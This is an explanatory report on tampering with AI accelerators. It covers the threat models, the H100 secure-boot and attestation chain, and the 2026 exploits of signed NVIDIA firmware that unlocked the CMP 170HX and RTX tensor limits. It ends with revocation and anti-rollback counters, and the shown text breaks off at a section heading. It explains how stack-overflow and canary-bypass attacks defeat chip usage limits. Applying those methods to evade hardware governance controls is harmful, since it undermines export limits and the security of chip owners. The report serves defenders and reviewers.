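# Protecting AI Hardware from Tampering: Firmware Rollback, Debug Interfaces, PCIe Interception and the Supply Chain

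## What can be tampered with, and by whom

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic that trains and runs AI models, together with its memory and circuit board. Most accelerators in data centres are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the American company NVIDIA designs most of those. Tampering with an accelerator means changing how it behaves, or getting data out of it, in a way its manufacturer did not intend. An attacker might load an old or altered version of the firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls the chip. They could also reopen a test port left over from the factory, attach a device to the wires between the accelerator and the rest of the server, or replace a part before the server reaches its buyer.

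People might tamper with AI hardware for very different reasons. A thief wants a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model. Scott Best, an engineer at the chip firm Rambus, told the trade publication Semiconductor Engineering that an adversary with the weights can install them in its own processor and skip the cost of training. A saboteur wants the model to give wrong answers. And some owners may want to remove a limit that a government or the manufacturer has put on their own chips, which conflicts with many of the usual assumptions about computer security.

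### The parts of an AI server

An AI server is an ordinary server with accelerators attached. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), Gu, Valdez and colleagues mapped the security parts of one with two AMD processors and eight NVIDIA H100 accelerators. Because NVIDIA keeps most of the H100's firmware closed, they modified the open parts of its driver, watched what passed between driver and chip, and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents. Some of the map is therefore inference. The H100 is no longer NVIDIA's newest chip, but a lot of the published research concerns it.

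The accelerator die is the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. Beside it in the same package are stacks of high-bandwidth memory (80 gigabytes on each H100 in that machine), which hold the model's weights while the chip works on them. The H100 does not encrypt this memory, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), though its successor, the B100, does. The packaging provides most of the protection for data on an H100. An attacker would have to open it and probe tiny connections, and Gu and colleagues note a high chance of ruining the silicon in the process. Fault injection also acts on the die, but it can be done without opening the package. The attacker briefly disturbs the chip's voltage or clock so that it skips or misreads a check.

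The die also carries several small processors that do no AI work. On the H100, the Foundation Security Processor starts early and checks the firmware of the GPU System Processor, which then manages the rest of the chip. A third unit, SEC2, decrypts incoming data and has sole access to the chip's identity key. It is unclear which unit reports the chip's condition to the outside, since an NVIDIA talk named the Foundation Security Processor and the patents name SEC2. Whoever controls these processors controls the accelerator, so attackers use altered firmware and fault injection against the checks they perform. Attackers can also bypass the checks through debug interfaces, the ports engineers use to halt a processor and read its internals, if these were left open or can be reopened.

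Firmware has to survive a power cut, so the accelerator loads it from a separate memory on the board. Anyone who can rewrite or replace that memory can present the accelerator with old or altered firmware at the next start. To guard against this, NVIDIA's H100 NVL, a plug-in card version of the H100, uses an external root-of-trust chip called the CEC. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) quotes the product brief: the CEC authenticates the contents of the firmware memory before it permits the GPU to boot.

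The host processor runs the operating system and sends work, including model weights, to the accelerators over PCIe, the standard high-speed link inside a server. An interposer, a device inserted into that link, can copy, change, delay or replay the traffic. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) cites the Hermes attack of 2021, in which researchers extracted entire models from unencrypted PCIe traffic. The H100's confidential mode encrypts this traffic but does not protect NVLink, the separate connection between accelerators.

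The baseboard management controller (BMC) and the network card are exposed because they connect the server to other machines. The BMC is a small computer on the server board that lets staff manage the machine remotely, and an intruder who takes it over can do the same. Gu and colleagues list it among the routes to the accelerator's configuration. The network card carries data between servers. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes putting a usage monitor there because the card sits on the accelerator's data path, a position that also makes it attractive to a thief. These components run their own firmware, often from different manufacturers. A supplier who tampers before delivery can target any part of the machine.

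### Firmware, signatures and trust

Firmware starts before the operating system and keeps running underneath it, often where the operating system can't inspect it. Antivirus tools and access rules that run above the firmware may therefore never detect that it has changed. Checking for changes has to be done from the hardware, and it relies on two pieces of mathematics.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number of fixed length, commonly 256 bits. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash as the first. A digital signature ties that hash to a person or company using two keys. The manufacturer keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign the hash of each firmware file. Every chip can carry the public key, which can be used to check signatures but not to make them.

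*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) points out that a chip that only checks signatures holds no secret worth extracting. However, an attacker who replaces the chip's public key or steals the manufacturer's private key can get the chip to accept any firmware they sign. A signature also proves only where the firmware came from, not that it is secure, so a three-year-old version with a known vulnerability still has a valid signature.

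Fuses help with the first of these. A fuse is a bit in the chip that the manufacturer can set once and nobody can set back, which makes it a good place for keys, settings and minimum version numbers. The H100 keeps its identity key in fuses, a different key for every chip. (This one is private, so here there is a secret to extract.)

In secure boot, each piece of firmware checks the next. This chain of checks starts from the root of trust, which nothing else checks. The root of trust is usually a small amount of fixed code in the silicon, plus a key or the hash of a key. If it is wrong, none of the later checks can be relied on.

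A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to protect against dishonest operators, who can be a threat even when the firmware is genuine. The hardware isolates an area so that the operating system outside it, and the administrator of that system, cannot read or change what is inside. On the H100, this works only with a matching TEE on the host processor, according to *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025).

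Attestation lets a verifier check a device remotely. The verifier sends a nonce, a fresh random number. The device includes the nonce in a report of its identity, firmware and settings, and signs the report with a key that traces back to the one in its fuses. The nonce prevents anyone from passing off an old report as a new one. The verifier learns which firmware the chip started with, but not whether someone has since clipped a probe to the board.

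### The owner as victim and the owner as adversary

Most commercial hardware security is designed for machines whose owner, or the customer renting them, wants the protection to work. It guards against network intruders, dishonest data centre workers and suppliers who alter parts. Cloud customers may also distrust the operator, and TEEs exist largely for that case. In all these cases, the people being protected help by installing updates, reading the attestation reports and complaining to the manufacturer when something looks wrong.

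Now suppose a government lets a company buy accelerators on condition that each one needs a usage licence, a signed message that allows a particular chip a limited amount of computation. The company would be better off without the limit, and it has physical access to the chips. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, follows cybersecurity convention in using "adversary" for anyone who tries to get round such a mechanism, including an ordinary company that wants to evade a regulation. An owner can spend years on an attack, control the power supply, refuse updates, keep the machine off the network and buy spare chips to destroy in testing.

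The owner of the chips may also be a smuggler. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes a reported case involving 2,400 AI chips. The smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, bought the chips from a reseller and installed them in a local data centre long enough to fool inspectors, then shipped them to China. A usage limit on those chips would have had to withstand tampering by an owner willing to go to that much trouble.

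The protections on sale today are mostly designed to protect the chip's owner. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains that a major motive for past work on chip security was to preserve users' privacy and confidentiality, whereas limits on AI chips make the users themselves possible attackers. Money presumably plays a part too, since cloud customers will pay to keep their data secret, but few people will pay extra for a chip that resists their own tampering.

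In the threat model for NVIDIA's confidential mode, as Gu and colleagues set it out, the attacker may control the host's operating system, tamper with PCIe traffic, rewrite the accelerator's firmware memory and remove the card from its slot. The model excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package to probe it. That may be reasonable for a cloud customer, because data centres have guards and anyone opening a chip there would attract attention, but an owner can open it in their own laboratory, where there are no guards. The model also excludes denial of service, because anyone who controls the host can switch the accelerator off. This exclusion hardly matters when the owner is the adversary, because they gain nothing by disabling their own chip.

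Ansari (2026) takes a similar view of the H100's existing features in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. The features grew out of concern about cloud customers sharing hardware, and a RAND report that Ansari cites found that they "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". CNAS goes further and counts insiders at American AI laboratories and data centres among the people the H100's protections cannot stop once they have physical access. The H100 therefore does not fully protect its owner from tampering by others either.

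Some devices are already designed to resist the people who hold them. An iPhone blocks unauthorised applications even when its owner wants them, and makers of smartcards and payment terminals have long had to assume that the holder is hostile. Designers of AI accelerators could borrow from this experience, but the methods don't transfer easily. O'Gara and colleagues observe that much of the research concerns low-power cards and microcontrollers, whereas an AI chip draws hundreds of watts and needs serious cooling, which makes it hard to seal in a box.

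### Who the attackers are

The table sorts attackers by what they can reach.

| Attacker | Access | Skills | Likely goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote intruder | The host or the BMC over a network; never touches the machine | Finding and exploiting flaws in software and firmware | Stealing model weights; altering outputs; hiding in firmware that survives a reinstallation |
| Insider with minutes of access | An open rack for a short time, perhaps an administrator's account | Modest, if someone else has prepared the device or the firmware | Stealing weights; planting something for later |
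| Owner with unlimited time | Full possession, spare chips, control of power and network | Whatever the owner can hire, from programmers to a hardware laboratory | Removing limits on use; faking reports about use |
| Supplier | Parts, boards or designs before delivery | Detailed knowledge of the product | Altering outputs; leaving a hidden way in, for weights or for control |
| State | Any of the above, by recruitment, purchase or pressure | Specialist chip laboratories, possibly secret knowledge of cryptographic flaws | All of the above |

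A state differs from the other attackers mainly in its budget and its ability to occupy several rows of the table at once. Ansari ranks attackers by resources instead. Commercial firms mostly look for logical flaws, such as firmware checks that a manufacturer implemented badly. Well-funded groups outside government can also use fault injection and measure power use, with tools that are sold openly. States can edit the circuits of a finished chip, but Ansari considers a compromised supplier their more serious route, because a backdoor added at the design or foundry stage reaches an entire production run. An article in the computing magazine ACM Queue notes that the only remedy for a malicious hardware insertion is to replace the device.

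Attackers also differ in how much they mind being caught. CNAS distinguishes contexts that are minimally, covertly and openly adversarial. In the minimal case, attackers spend little and are very averse to getting caught. Covert attackers will spend substantial sums but still need to hide, so occasional inspections may deter them. Open attackers do not care about being caught, so the hardware itself has to resist their tampering. An owner can suddenly move from covert to open, for instance when a government decides to leave an agreement.

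### Cost per chip

An attacker with enough money and enough chips to ruin in the attempt can usually break a chip, so it is usually more useful to ask how much it costs per chip to break a large number of them. Petrie argued in 2024 that the most worrying attacks are those that someone can apply cheaply to thousands of chips. In the 2025 paper, Petrie set the goal of preventing unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips, and the imagined opponent was a clandestine project with a billion dollars.

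The arithmetic is short. Let F be the cost of working out an attack, n the number of chips, and c the labour and breakage for each chip. Then

cost per chip = F/n + c.

For a firmware flaw, the one-time cost of developing the attack, F, may be large, but the cost per server, c, is close to zero because a script installs the exploit and anyone can copy the script. For physical changes to the board, c never gets close to zero, because someone has to open every server and some of the boards will be ruined.

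In this example, with invented figures, an owner has 10,000 chips with a usage limit. One team offers to find a firmware flaw for $3 million, or $300 per chip, after which the owner can unlock each chip remotely at almost no cost. Another team already has a method that involves working on each board. It needs $200,000 of equipment and eight hours of a technician's time per chip at $100 an hour, and it destroys one board in twenty, each worth $30,000. Labour comes to $8 million and destroyed boards to $15 million, so the total with equipment is $23.2 million, or $2,320 per chip. The work would also occupy 40 technicians for a year, all of whom would have to keep it secret. With 100,000 chips, the firmware attack falls to $30 per chip, while the board work stays at about $2,300.

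With only ten chips, the firmware flaw is the more expensive method, at $300,000 per chip compared with about $22,300 for the board work. On these figures, the two methods cost the same at roughly 1,200 chips.

Even $2,320 is little compared with the price of a $30,000 board, so an owner who badly wants to remove the limit might pay it. Ansari requires only that circumventing a protection cost commercial and non-state actors more than complying with it. That standard is sensible, but whether a protection meets it depends on how much the limit costs the owner. Manual rework may also extend beyond a few boards. O'Gara and colleagues mention reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that rebuilt consumer graphics cards for AI use in data centres. This work did not involve defeating a security feature, but the reports suggest that manual rework can become an industry when it is profitable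 enough.

One kind of attack can also turn into the other. If every chip of a given model held the same secret key, a laboratory could spend months extracting the key from a single sample and then publish it, and others could attack the next chip without repeating the delicate physical work. Giving each chip its own key prevents this, and Petrie recommends doing so for any secret that has to stay on the device.

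Cost per chip is a poor guide to which attack a thief would use to steal a model's weights, because one server, or the handful that a company has spread a large model across, may hold all the weights. With so few boards to attack, a method that is expensive per board can still be the cheaper choice.

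## Allowing only the manufacturer's firmware to run

A firmware attack takes almost no effort to repeat on another chip, so it matters a great deal whether an accelerator will run firmware that its manufacturer never signed. Secure boot is meant to prevent that. In 2026, researchers and hobbyists removed NVIDIA's limits from two groups of its products by exploiting flaws in firmware that NVIDIA had signed. They did not get any unsigned firmware past the signature checks.

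### How an H100 starts

Secure boot begins with a boot ROM, a small program that the manufacturer builds into the silicon. Not even the manufacturer can alter it later. The security news site Red Hot Cyber reports that a researcher called Katze copied the boot ROM out of the Tegra X2, an NVIDIA processor in the Magic Leap One headset, and found a serious flaw in its USB recovery mode. NVIDIA can't fix the flaw with an update because the code is part of the chip.

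On the H100, the first changeable firmware belongs to the Foundation Security Processor (FSP). The FSP's boot ROM checks this firmware, and so does an external root-of-trust chip, the CEC, which Gu and colleagues identify as Microchip's CEC1736. The H100 NVL card has this chip, but other boards may lack it. An NVIDIA engineer describing the boot order on the company's developer forum listed the CEC only "if present".

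The next two pieces of firmware come from NVIDIA's driver, the program through which the operating system controls the accelerator, rather than from the board. One is a small loader, and the other is the Resource Manager, which runs on the GPU System Processor (GSP) and manages the chip. When the driver starts the GPU, it puts both in ordinary host memory, then sends the FSP a message containing the loader's address, hash, signature and public key. The FSP copies the loader and verifies the signature before the loader can run. The loader then copies in the Resource Manager, checks it too, and starts it.

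The copying has to come before the checking because whoever controls the host can change the host's memory. They could otherwise present a genuine file for the check and swap it before the chip ran it. The public key in the message must also be checked, because an attacker can generate a pair of keys, sign some firmware and send the matching public key with it. The FSP presumably compares the key it receives with a key or hash it already holds.

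| Firmware | Where it comes from | What checks it |
|---|---|---|
| FSP boot ROM | The silicon | Nothing |
| FSP firmware | Firmware memory on the board | The FSP boot ROM, and the CEC where there is one |
| GSP loader | NVIDIA's driver, on the host | The FSP |
| GSP Resource Manager | NVIDIA's driver, on the host | The GSP loader |
| SEC2 firmware | Unclear | Probably the GSP, which starts SEC2 |

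The last row is uncertain because the handover from the GSP to SEC2, the processor that decrypts incoming data, happens inside the chip, where Gu and colleagues could not observe it. The order also changes between products. The researchers found signs in NVIDIA's driver code that SEC2 can start the GSP on Blackwell, the generation after the H100.

The H100 also measures its firmware by hashing the code and keeping the result. It combines some of these measurements with a secret from its fuses to derive the key that signs its attestation reports. A measurement only records what ran so that someone else can judge it later, and unlike a signature check, it can't stop the wrong file from running.

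Each stage starts the next only after a successful check, so a failed check should leave an H100 unusable. Other designs try to repair themselves. The US standards agency NIST's guidelines SP 800-193 cover recovery as well as protection and detection. Help Net Security's *Lattice Sentry 5.0 brings quantum-resistant firmware security to AI data centers* (2026) reports Lattice Semiconductor's claim that its product follows these guidelines and automatically restores damaged board firmware. The recovery copy needs the same checks as the original, including a version check. Otherwise an attacker could damage the current firmware to bring back an older one.

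None of these checks covers the driver. The H100 still worked with the driver that Gu and colleagues had modified. The host's owner can therefore choose which driver to run and use it to send almost anything to the signed firmware, which must safely handle whatever it receives.

### A flaw in signed firmware

In the June 2026 paper *A Canary in the Crypto Mine*, Jon Pry of Arizona State University showed what an attacker can do with a flaw in validly signed firmware. Pry worked on the CMP 170HX, a card NVIDIA launched in 2021 for mining cryptocurrency. The card uses the same GA100 chip as NVIDIA's A100 accelerator, but NVIDIA had hidden most of the memory, slowed the arithmetic and restricted the PCIe link.

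Fuses in the chip record these limits permanently, but firmware reads the fuses and applies the limits, and registers in the chip (small control settings) can override the fuses' values. Ordinary software can't write to those registers. On this generation of chips, a security processor called Falcon controls access to them. vbe0201 explains in *How Not to Provide Secure Access to a Secret* that Falcon opens restricted registers only to cryptographically signed code. Pry did not have NVIDIA's signing key, so the attack had to make NVIDIA's own code open the registers.

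Pry found a memory error in a start-up program that NVIDIA had signed. King of Computer Media's *Best-value modded AI card appears! NVIDIA CMP 170HX mining card cracked* (2026), a Taiwanese technology site's summary of the paper, places the error in a routine that checked signatures. The routine copied a signature into a fixed-size space in memory, but it took the length from a field that the attacker could set. If the length was too large, the copy overwrote the memory after that space.

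The next item in memory is often a return address, which a program stores in an area called the stack when it calls a subroutine, so that it knows where to resume afterwards. An attacker who overwrites this address controls what the processor does next, and can make it run fragments of the signed program in an order that its programmers never intended. The program file still matches its signature because the attacker changed only the working memory, after the check.

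Compilers have a standard defence against this, the stack canary. *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026) describes a canary as a secret value placed between a subroutine's data and its return address. An overflow that runs from the data to the return address overwrites the canary on the way. Before the subroutine returns, the program checks whether the value has changed, and stops if it has.

Falcon's firmware had a canary, but it kept the reference copy in writable memory, where the overflow could reach it. Pry filled the whole stretch of memory, including the canary and its reference copy, with one repeated value. The two still matched, so the program kept running.

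*Protecting the stack with PACed canaries* (2019) had already listed this weakness, a reference value that an attacker can overwrite, among the common faults of canaries. *PIMROP* (2026) reports a related failure on commercial chips that compute inside their memory, where the guard was a fixed, known number. When the attackers wrote that same number back over the guard, the check missed the attack in all ten runs. When they wrote a repeated pattern over the guard instead, the check detected it all ten times. The repeated pattern worked on Falcon because it also overwrote the reference value.

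King of Computer Media also explains why ordinary testing could miss the error. Direct memory access (DMA), a mechanism that moves data without the processor copying each piece, made the oversized copy. In the program this looks like a few register settings, which common analysis tools don't recognise as a copy. Falcon's start-up code behaves identically every time, so Pry could rehearse the attack in a simulator without seeing inside the real chip.

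### What the mining card gained

The reported results are inconsistent. King of Computer Media reports a 31-fold gain in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, but its figures of 0.39 and 94 trillion operations per second would be a gain of about 241 times. The 31-fold gain is probably right, and the 94 trillion probably isn't an ordinary 32-bit rate. King of Computer Media also puts 0.39 trillion at 2 per cent of the A100's rate, which makes the A100's rate about 19.5 trillion. TechRadar's *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX* lists 70 compute units for the card and 108 for the A100. In proportion to its compute units, the card would reach about 12.6 trillion, close to the 12.1 trillion that a 31-fold gain would give.

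Sources also disagree on the number of PCIe lanes. King of Computer Media reports that the card went from one lane to sixteen. The hardware news site Tom's Hardware gives four lanes before and after, and TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Crypto Mining Processor 170HX Card Spotted with 164 MH/s Hash Rate* (2021) also reported four. Four fits the evidence better, since King of Computer Media itself notes that NVIDIA left off the components that the other twelve lanes need. The software moved the link from first- to second-generation PCIe, which doubles the speed of each lane. Using all sixteen lanes would require soldering on the missing parts.

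King of Computer Media reports that a CMP 170HX sold with 10 gigabytes of memory had 80 gigabytes that passed a test of writing and reading back every address. According to Tom's Hardware, users had confirmed only 40 gigabytes. The figures may differ because the usable memory varies from card to card. NVIDIA made the CMP 170HX from chips that had failed the A100's quality standards, so some of the hidden memory may be faulty.

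Several limits remained. The software could not enable third-generation PCIe or the memory's built-in error correction, and TechRadar reports that a community tool based on earlier work left NVLink and the A100's partitioning feature untouched. (A voltage attack published in November 2026 went further.) Pry describes the remaining limits as having "no method found", which is a weaker claim than saying they are secure.

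Second-hand prices give a rough idea of what the limits were worth. Tom's Hardware reports that the card's price on eBay jumped from around $250 to over $1,000 when news of the exploit spread. Buyers were willing to pay roughly $750 more for a card they could unlock with software at almost no further cost.

### The unlock of consumer graphics cards

In October 2026 hobbyists used the same underlying flaw on ordinary graphics cards. NVIDIA's GeForce RTX cards have tensor cores, which multiply blocks of numbers for AI. On the RTX 20, 30 and 40 series, NVIDIA halves the speed of these cores when they add up 16-bit products at 32-bit precision, a common way to run AI models. According to Le Comptoir du Hardware's *Des moddeurs lèvent une limitation des Tensor Cores sur les GeForce RTX* (2026), NVIDIA has not officially explained the limit.

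The settings that control this speed are in registers that the host cannot write. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 20, 30, and 40-series GPUs hacked* explains that the signed start-up firmware for SEC2 has a stack overflow, which the exploit uses to open the registers to writes before NVIDIA's driver takes over. The discovery came after NVIDIA mistakenly published a debugging version of that firmware encrypted with a publicly known test key. Until then, encryption had kept people from reading the firmware, which already contained the flaw.

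The advertised doubling is real for the peak rate, but most tasks gain less.

| Card | Measurement | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | Peak 16-bit tensor rate, from about 166 to 332 trillion operations per second | 100% |
| RTX 4090 | Multiplying large matrices, one owner's test | 12–34%, or up to 20% in another 16-bit format |
| RTX 3090 Ti | Multiplying large matrices, one user's test | 35%, or 80% in another 16-bit format |
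| RTX 30 series | A language model processing its prompt | 14–36% |
| RTX 30 series | A language model generating its answer | About none |

A language model has to fetch its weights from memory for each new piece of its answer, so memory speed usually limits its speed more than arithmetic does. Power limits may explain some of the other differences. Individual owners ran the tests on different cards and software, so the percentages are only a guide. A regulation based on peak rate would still have to treat an unlocked RTX 4090 as having twice the peak rate of the card NVIDIA sold.

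The change disappears when the card loses power, though software can apply it again at each start. Tom's Hardware's *Open-source USB tool unlocks Nvidia's half-speed GPU AI limiter on Windows* describes a later version that runs from a USB stick. It works only if the host computer's own secure boot is off or the owner has set the host to trust the tool. A data centre that enforces secure boot can stop its staff from using the USB version, but an owner can change the setting.

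### NVIDIA's newer security processors

NVIDIA has been replacing Falcon with processors based on RISC-V, an open processor design. Gu and colleagues describe the FSP, GSP and SEC2 on the H100 as RISC-V microcontrollers. NVIDIA engineers presented the wider design at the Black Hat and DEF CON security conferences in 2025. It includes a formally verified separation kernel and protections against fault injection.

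A separation kernel is a small program that divides a processor's work into compartments and controls what each one can reach. Under one, a routine that reads signatures could run without being able to open restricted registers, so an attacker who took over that routine would need another flaw to do what Pry did. Formal verification means proving mathematically that code meets a written specification. A proof about the kernel doesn't catch mistakes in the specification, and it doesn't cover the programs in the compartments.

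Memory protection would also have to cover DMA. A processor's own protection normally applies only to the instructions it runs, so separate hardware has to restrict copies made by a DMA engine. Without that hardware, a design might still have allowed Pry's overflow. There are also better ways to guard return addresses. *CHERI under Fault Injection* describes the shadow stack, a protected second copy of the addresses that the processor compares with the originals. *Protecting the stack with PACed canaries* proposes canaries that Arm processors compute when needed, so that no reference value has to be stored in memory.

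Fault injection can make the processor skip a signature check, even one that is written correctly. Designers can protect against this by repeating important checks or adding sensors that reset the chip when the voltage is abnormal.

King of Computer Media presents Pry's findings as a challenge to confidential computing on the H100 and Blackwell. The findings do show that a signature alone is not a good reason to trust privileged firmware. However, Pry's attack worked on an older chip with a Falcon processor, and the developer of one of the RTX tools said on Hacker News that the H100's generation and Blackwell were "out of scope for this approach". That suggests the method doesn't carry over to the newer chips, though they may still have other flaws.

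### Stolen keys and revocation

An attacker who steals the manufacturer's private key doesn't need to find a flaw, because the chip will accept any firmware they sign. Attestation may still reveal the attack, but only if someone checks the device's reports. On the H100, a verifier compares the measurements in the report with a list of approved values from NVIDIA, and the measurements of the attacker's firmware should not be on that list.

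In 2023 an extortion group that had broken into MSI, a Taiwanese maker of computers and motherboards, published files from the company's network. The security firm Binarly found private signing keys among them, including keys for Boot Guard, Intel's secure boot for the host processor. Boot Guard relies on a hash, burned into fuses, of the computer maker's key, so MSI could not simply replace that key on machines it had already sold.

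Revocation means telling devices to stop trusting a key. Manufacturers can prepare for it by giving each chip several public keys and a fuse to cancel each one. If someone steals a key, the manufacturer signs its current firmware with the next key, distributes it, and then sends a command that sets the fuse for the stolen key. The command has to come last because a chip that cancels the stolen key before installing the newly signed firmware will reject the firmware it has and fail to start. Revocation also depends on the owner installing the update, and an owner who wants to run firmware signed with the stolen key won't install it.

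NVIDIA also runs an online service where a verifier can check whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates that establish an H100's identity. If so, the verifier can refuse to send the chip any work or data. Revocation doesn't stop the chip from running, so it is more useful to a cloud customer than to a government trying to limit what the chip's owner can do.

Revoking a signing key is also the wrong fix for the 2026 flaws, because no key was stolen. NVIDIA can sign corrected firmware, but the chip will still accept the flawed version unless it has an anti-rollback counter, which stores the minimum version number allowed to run.

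Advances in mathematics or computing could have the same effect as stealing the private key. A large enough quantum computer could work out the private key from the public key in many current signature schemes. Accelerators and their servers may stay in use for years with the same keys in silicon, which is a reason to choose signature schemes designed to withstand quantum attacks. Lattice says its product supports three such schemes: ML-DSA, LMS and XMSS.

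### What a reviewer should ask for

A product that "supports secure boot" may not have the checks switched on. On many phone chips, checking begins only after the manufacturer burns the hash of its key into fuses. hhj4ck's *secboot off qcm2150* describes a phone that accepted an arbitrary start-up image, apparently because it left the factory with those fuses unset.

A check may also test the wrong thing. Android Authority's *New Qualcomm exploit chain brings bootloader unlocking freedom to Android flagships* reports that one start-up stage on recent phones looked for an application in a certain part of storage but did not verify that it was authentic. The phone would therefore run unsigned code even if every earlier stage worked correctly.

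A reviewer of AI hardware should therefore ask the manufacturer for:

- A list of every processor on the board that runs firmware, including those on the BMC and network card, with the component that checks each one and the key it uses. A processor with no entry for its check probably has none.
- Fuse readings from production units, taken by someone other than the manufacturer. Results from engineering samples are not enough, because manufacturers often leave checks off while they develop a product.
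- Results from offering each stage a file with one changed byte, a file signed with the wrong key and a file with no signature. The device should refuse all three. If it starts and merely records a different hash, it measures the firmware without enforcing anything.
- A description of what happens after a refusal, and evidence that any recovery copy passes the same checks.
- An independent analysis of the signed code for memory errors that explicitly covers DMA. Pry recommends that buyers of shared GPU systems require this.
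- An account of who can use the signing keys, and a demonstration on a production chip that the manufacturer can revoke one. A key that also signs test or debugging firmware deserves particular attention.
- A list of signed versions with known security flaws, and a test showing that the device refuses to load them.

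## Blocking the return of old firmware

Rollback means installing an older firmware version that the manufacturer once signed. Secure boot doesn't prevent it, because the old file still carries a valid signature and the manufacturer can't recall every copy. An attacker who can't break the current firmware can therefore install an earlier version and exploit a published flaw in it. An owner who wants to escape a usage limit may not need a flaw, only a version from before the limit was added.

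Intruders already use this method on other equipment. MITRE's *TID-216*, an entry in a catalogue of threats to embedded devices, describes how the hacking group BlackTech downgraded firmware, used old vulnerabilities to alter it in memory, and then moved from companies' small foreign subsidiaries to their headquarters. Some products' update features do nothing to prevent a downgrade. The vulnerability database GCVE lists this as a 2025 flaw in Tesla's Wall Connector, a car charger.

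### The stored minimum

The usual defence is an anti-rollback counter, a minimum version number that the device stores and can only raise. If v is the version of a firmware file and m is the stored minimum, the device follows two rules:

- Run the file only if its signature is valid and v ≥ m.
- Raise m when told to by an authorised source, and never lower it.

The device has to check v at every start as well as during an update, because someone with access to the board can write to the firmware memory directly. v must also be in the signed part of the file, or an attacker could edit the number.

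This number is usually separate from the release number that customers see. Trusted Firmware-M's *Rollback protection in TF-M secure boot*, which covers open-source firmware for small Arm processors, tells manufacturers to raise the security version, which it calls the security counter, when a release fixes a security flaw. Other releases can leave it unchanged. An operator who runs into an ordinary bug can then return to an earlier release, provided both releases have the same security version.

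The order of steps in an update matters because raising m is permanent. Suppose an accelerator runs security version 6 with m = 6, and version 7 fixes a flaw. The board has room for two copies of the firmware.

| Step | Running version | Other copy | m | If version 7 turns out to be faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install version 7 beside version 6 | 6 | 7 | 6 | Version 6 is still running |
| Boot version 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 | The device can return to version 6 |
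| Confirm that it works under normal load | 7 | 6 | 6 | The device can return to version 6 |
| Replace the other copy, then raise m | 7 | 7 | 7 | Only version 7 or later can start |
| Read m back to confirm the change | 7 | 7 | 7 | Only version 7 or later can start |

If the operator raises m, the lowest firmware version the device accepts, to 7 before testing version 7, and that version fails to start, the device will refuse version 6 as well. The machine is then unusable until someone can install a working version numbered 7 or higher, which may require removing the board. If the change to m fails, the machine still works normally, so an operator who forgets to read m back may not notice that an attacker can still install version 6.

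### Counting with fuses

Storing m in fuses makes counting awkward because a fuse bit can change from 0 to 1 but not back. An ordinary binary counter goes from 5 to 6 by changing 101 to 110, which requires clearing the last bit. The chip can burn the middle bit, but that gives 111, or 7.

Designers therefore burn one bit for each step: 0000, 0001, 0011, 0111, 1111. The value is the number of burned bits. Each increase has to burn at least one new bit, and a burned bit can't be used again, so n fuses allow at most n increases under any encoding. Microchip describes a counter that uses 255 fuse bits to cover the same range as an ordinary 8-bit number.

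A manufacturer that expects four security increments a year for ten years needs 40 bits. It may also want to store each bit in more than one fuse. CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification* recommends three copies for some counters, and treats a bit as burned if any of the three reads 1, because fuses are much more likely to stick at 0 than to change to 1 by themselves. Three copies of all 40 bits would take 120 fuses.

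That specification belongs to Caliptra, an open-source root of trust that companies can build into their own chips. The main specification, to which AMD, Microsoft and NVIDIA contributed, requires each of Caliptra's own counters to reach at least 64 (CHIPS Alliance, 2024), which is enough for 16 years at four increments a year. According to the documentation for CHIPS Alliance's start-up code, the firmware counter has 128 bits, enough for 32 years at that rate.

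Counters for other parts of the chip may run out much sooner. In Caliptra's example configuration, these optional counters have only eight steps each, enough for two years at the same pace. A device that runs out of steps keeps enforcing the highest minimum version it reached, but the counter can't block any flawed version released after that. To block one, the manufacturer would have to revoke the key that signed it.

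An attacker who could raise m could also disable the machine by setting m above every existing firmware version. Caliptra limits this risk by letting only fixed ROM code burn these fuses, before any changeable firmware starts, and only when a correctly signed image specifies it. A power cut during burning can't reduce the value, and the device retries the burn at the next start.

### What NVIDIA documents

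NVIDIA has published little about the counters in its data-centre accelerators. The H100 NVL product brief that Petrie quotes lists rollback protection among the functions of the CEC, the card's external root-of-trust chip. Petrie reasons that the card must have secure memory to store the oldest firmware version it will accept, but could not determine how much of that memory was free.

*FWSEC (Firmware Security)* (2025), posted to the Linux kernel mailing list by developers of Nova, an open-source Linux driver for NVIDIA GPUs, describes a start-up program called FWSEC. The program runs in a highly privileged mode, verifies firmware after the GPU resets, and loads further programs. The description covers NVIDIA chips up to Ampere, the generation before the H100. FWSEC can carry several signatures for different fuse versions, and Nova reads the version from the chip's fuses to select the matching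 one. The owner can change the driver, so this selection does not prevent rollback. The chip itself presumably rejects a signature for the wrong version.

NVIDIA's *Rollback Protection* describes how Jetson Orin, the company's range of small computers for robots and other machines, uses 128 fuse bits to record the minimum version of a configuration table. The table lists minimum versions for most of the firmware that loads later, because the chip doesn't have enough fuses to give every component its own counter. An attacker can't edit the table if secure boot is on, and can't restore an old table if its version is below the value in the fuses.

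In NVIDIA's example, an operator installs version 3 of one component and then replaces it with version 1. At the next start, the device finds that the table requires version 3 and stops. However, the fuse value doesn't rise unless the customer has burned another fuse to enable this feature. Without it, an attacker should be able to restore the old table and the old component together, and the device would accept both. A test that replaces only the component would miss this weakness, because the device would still stop.

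### When to raise the minimum

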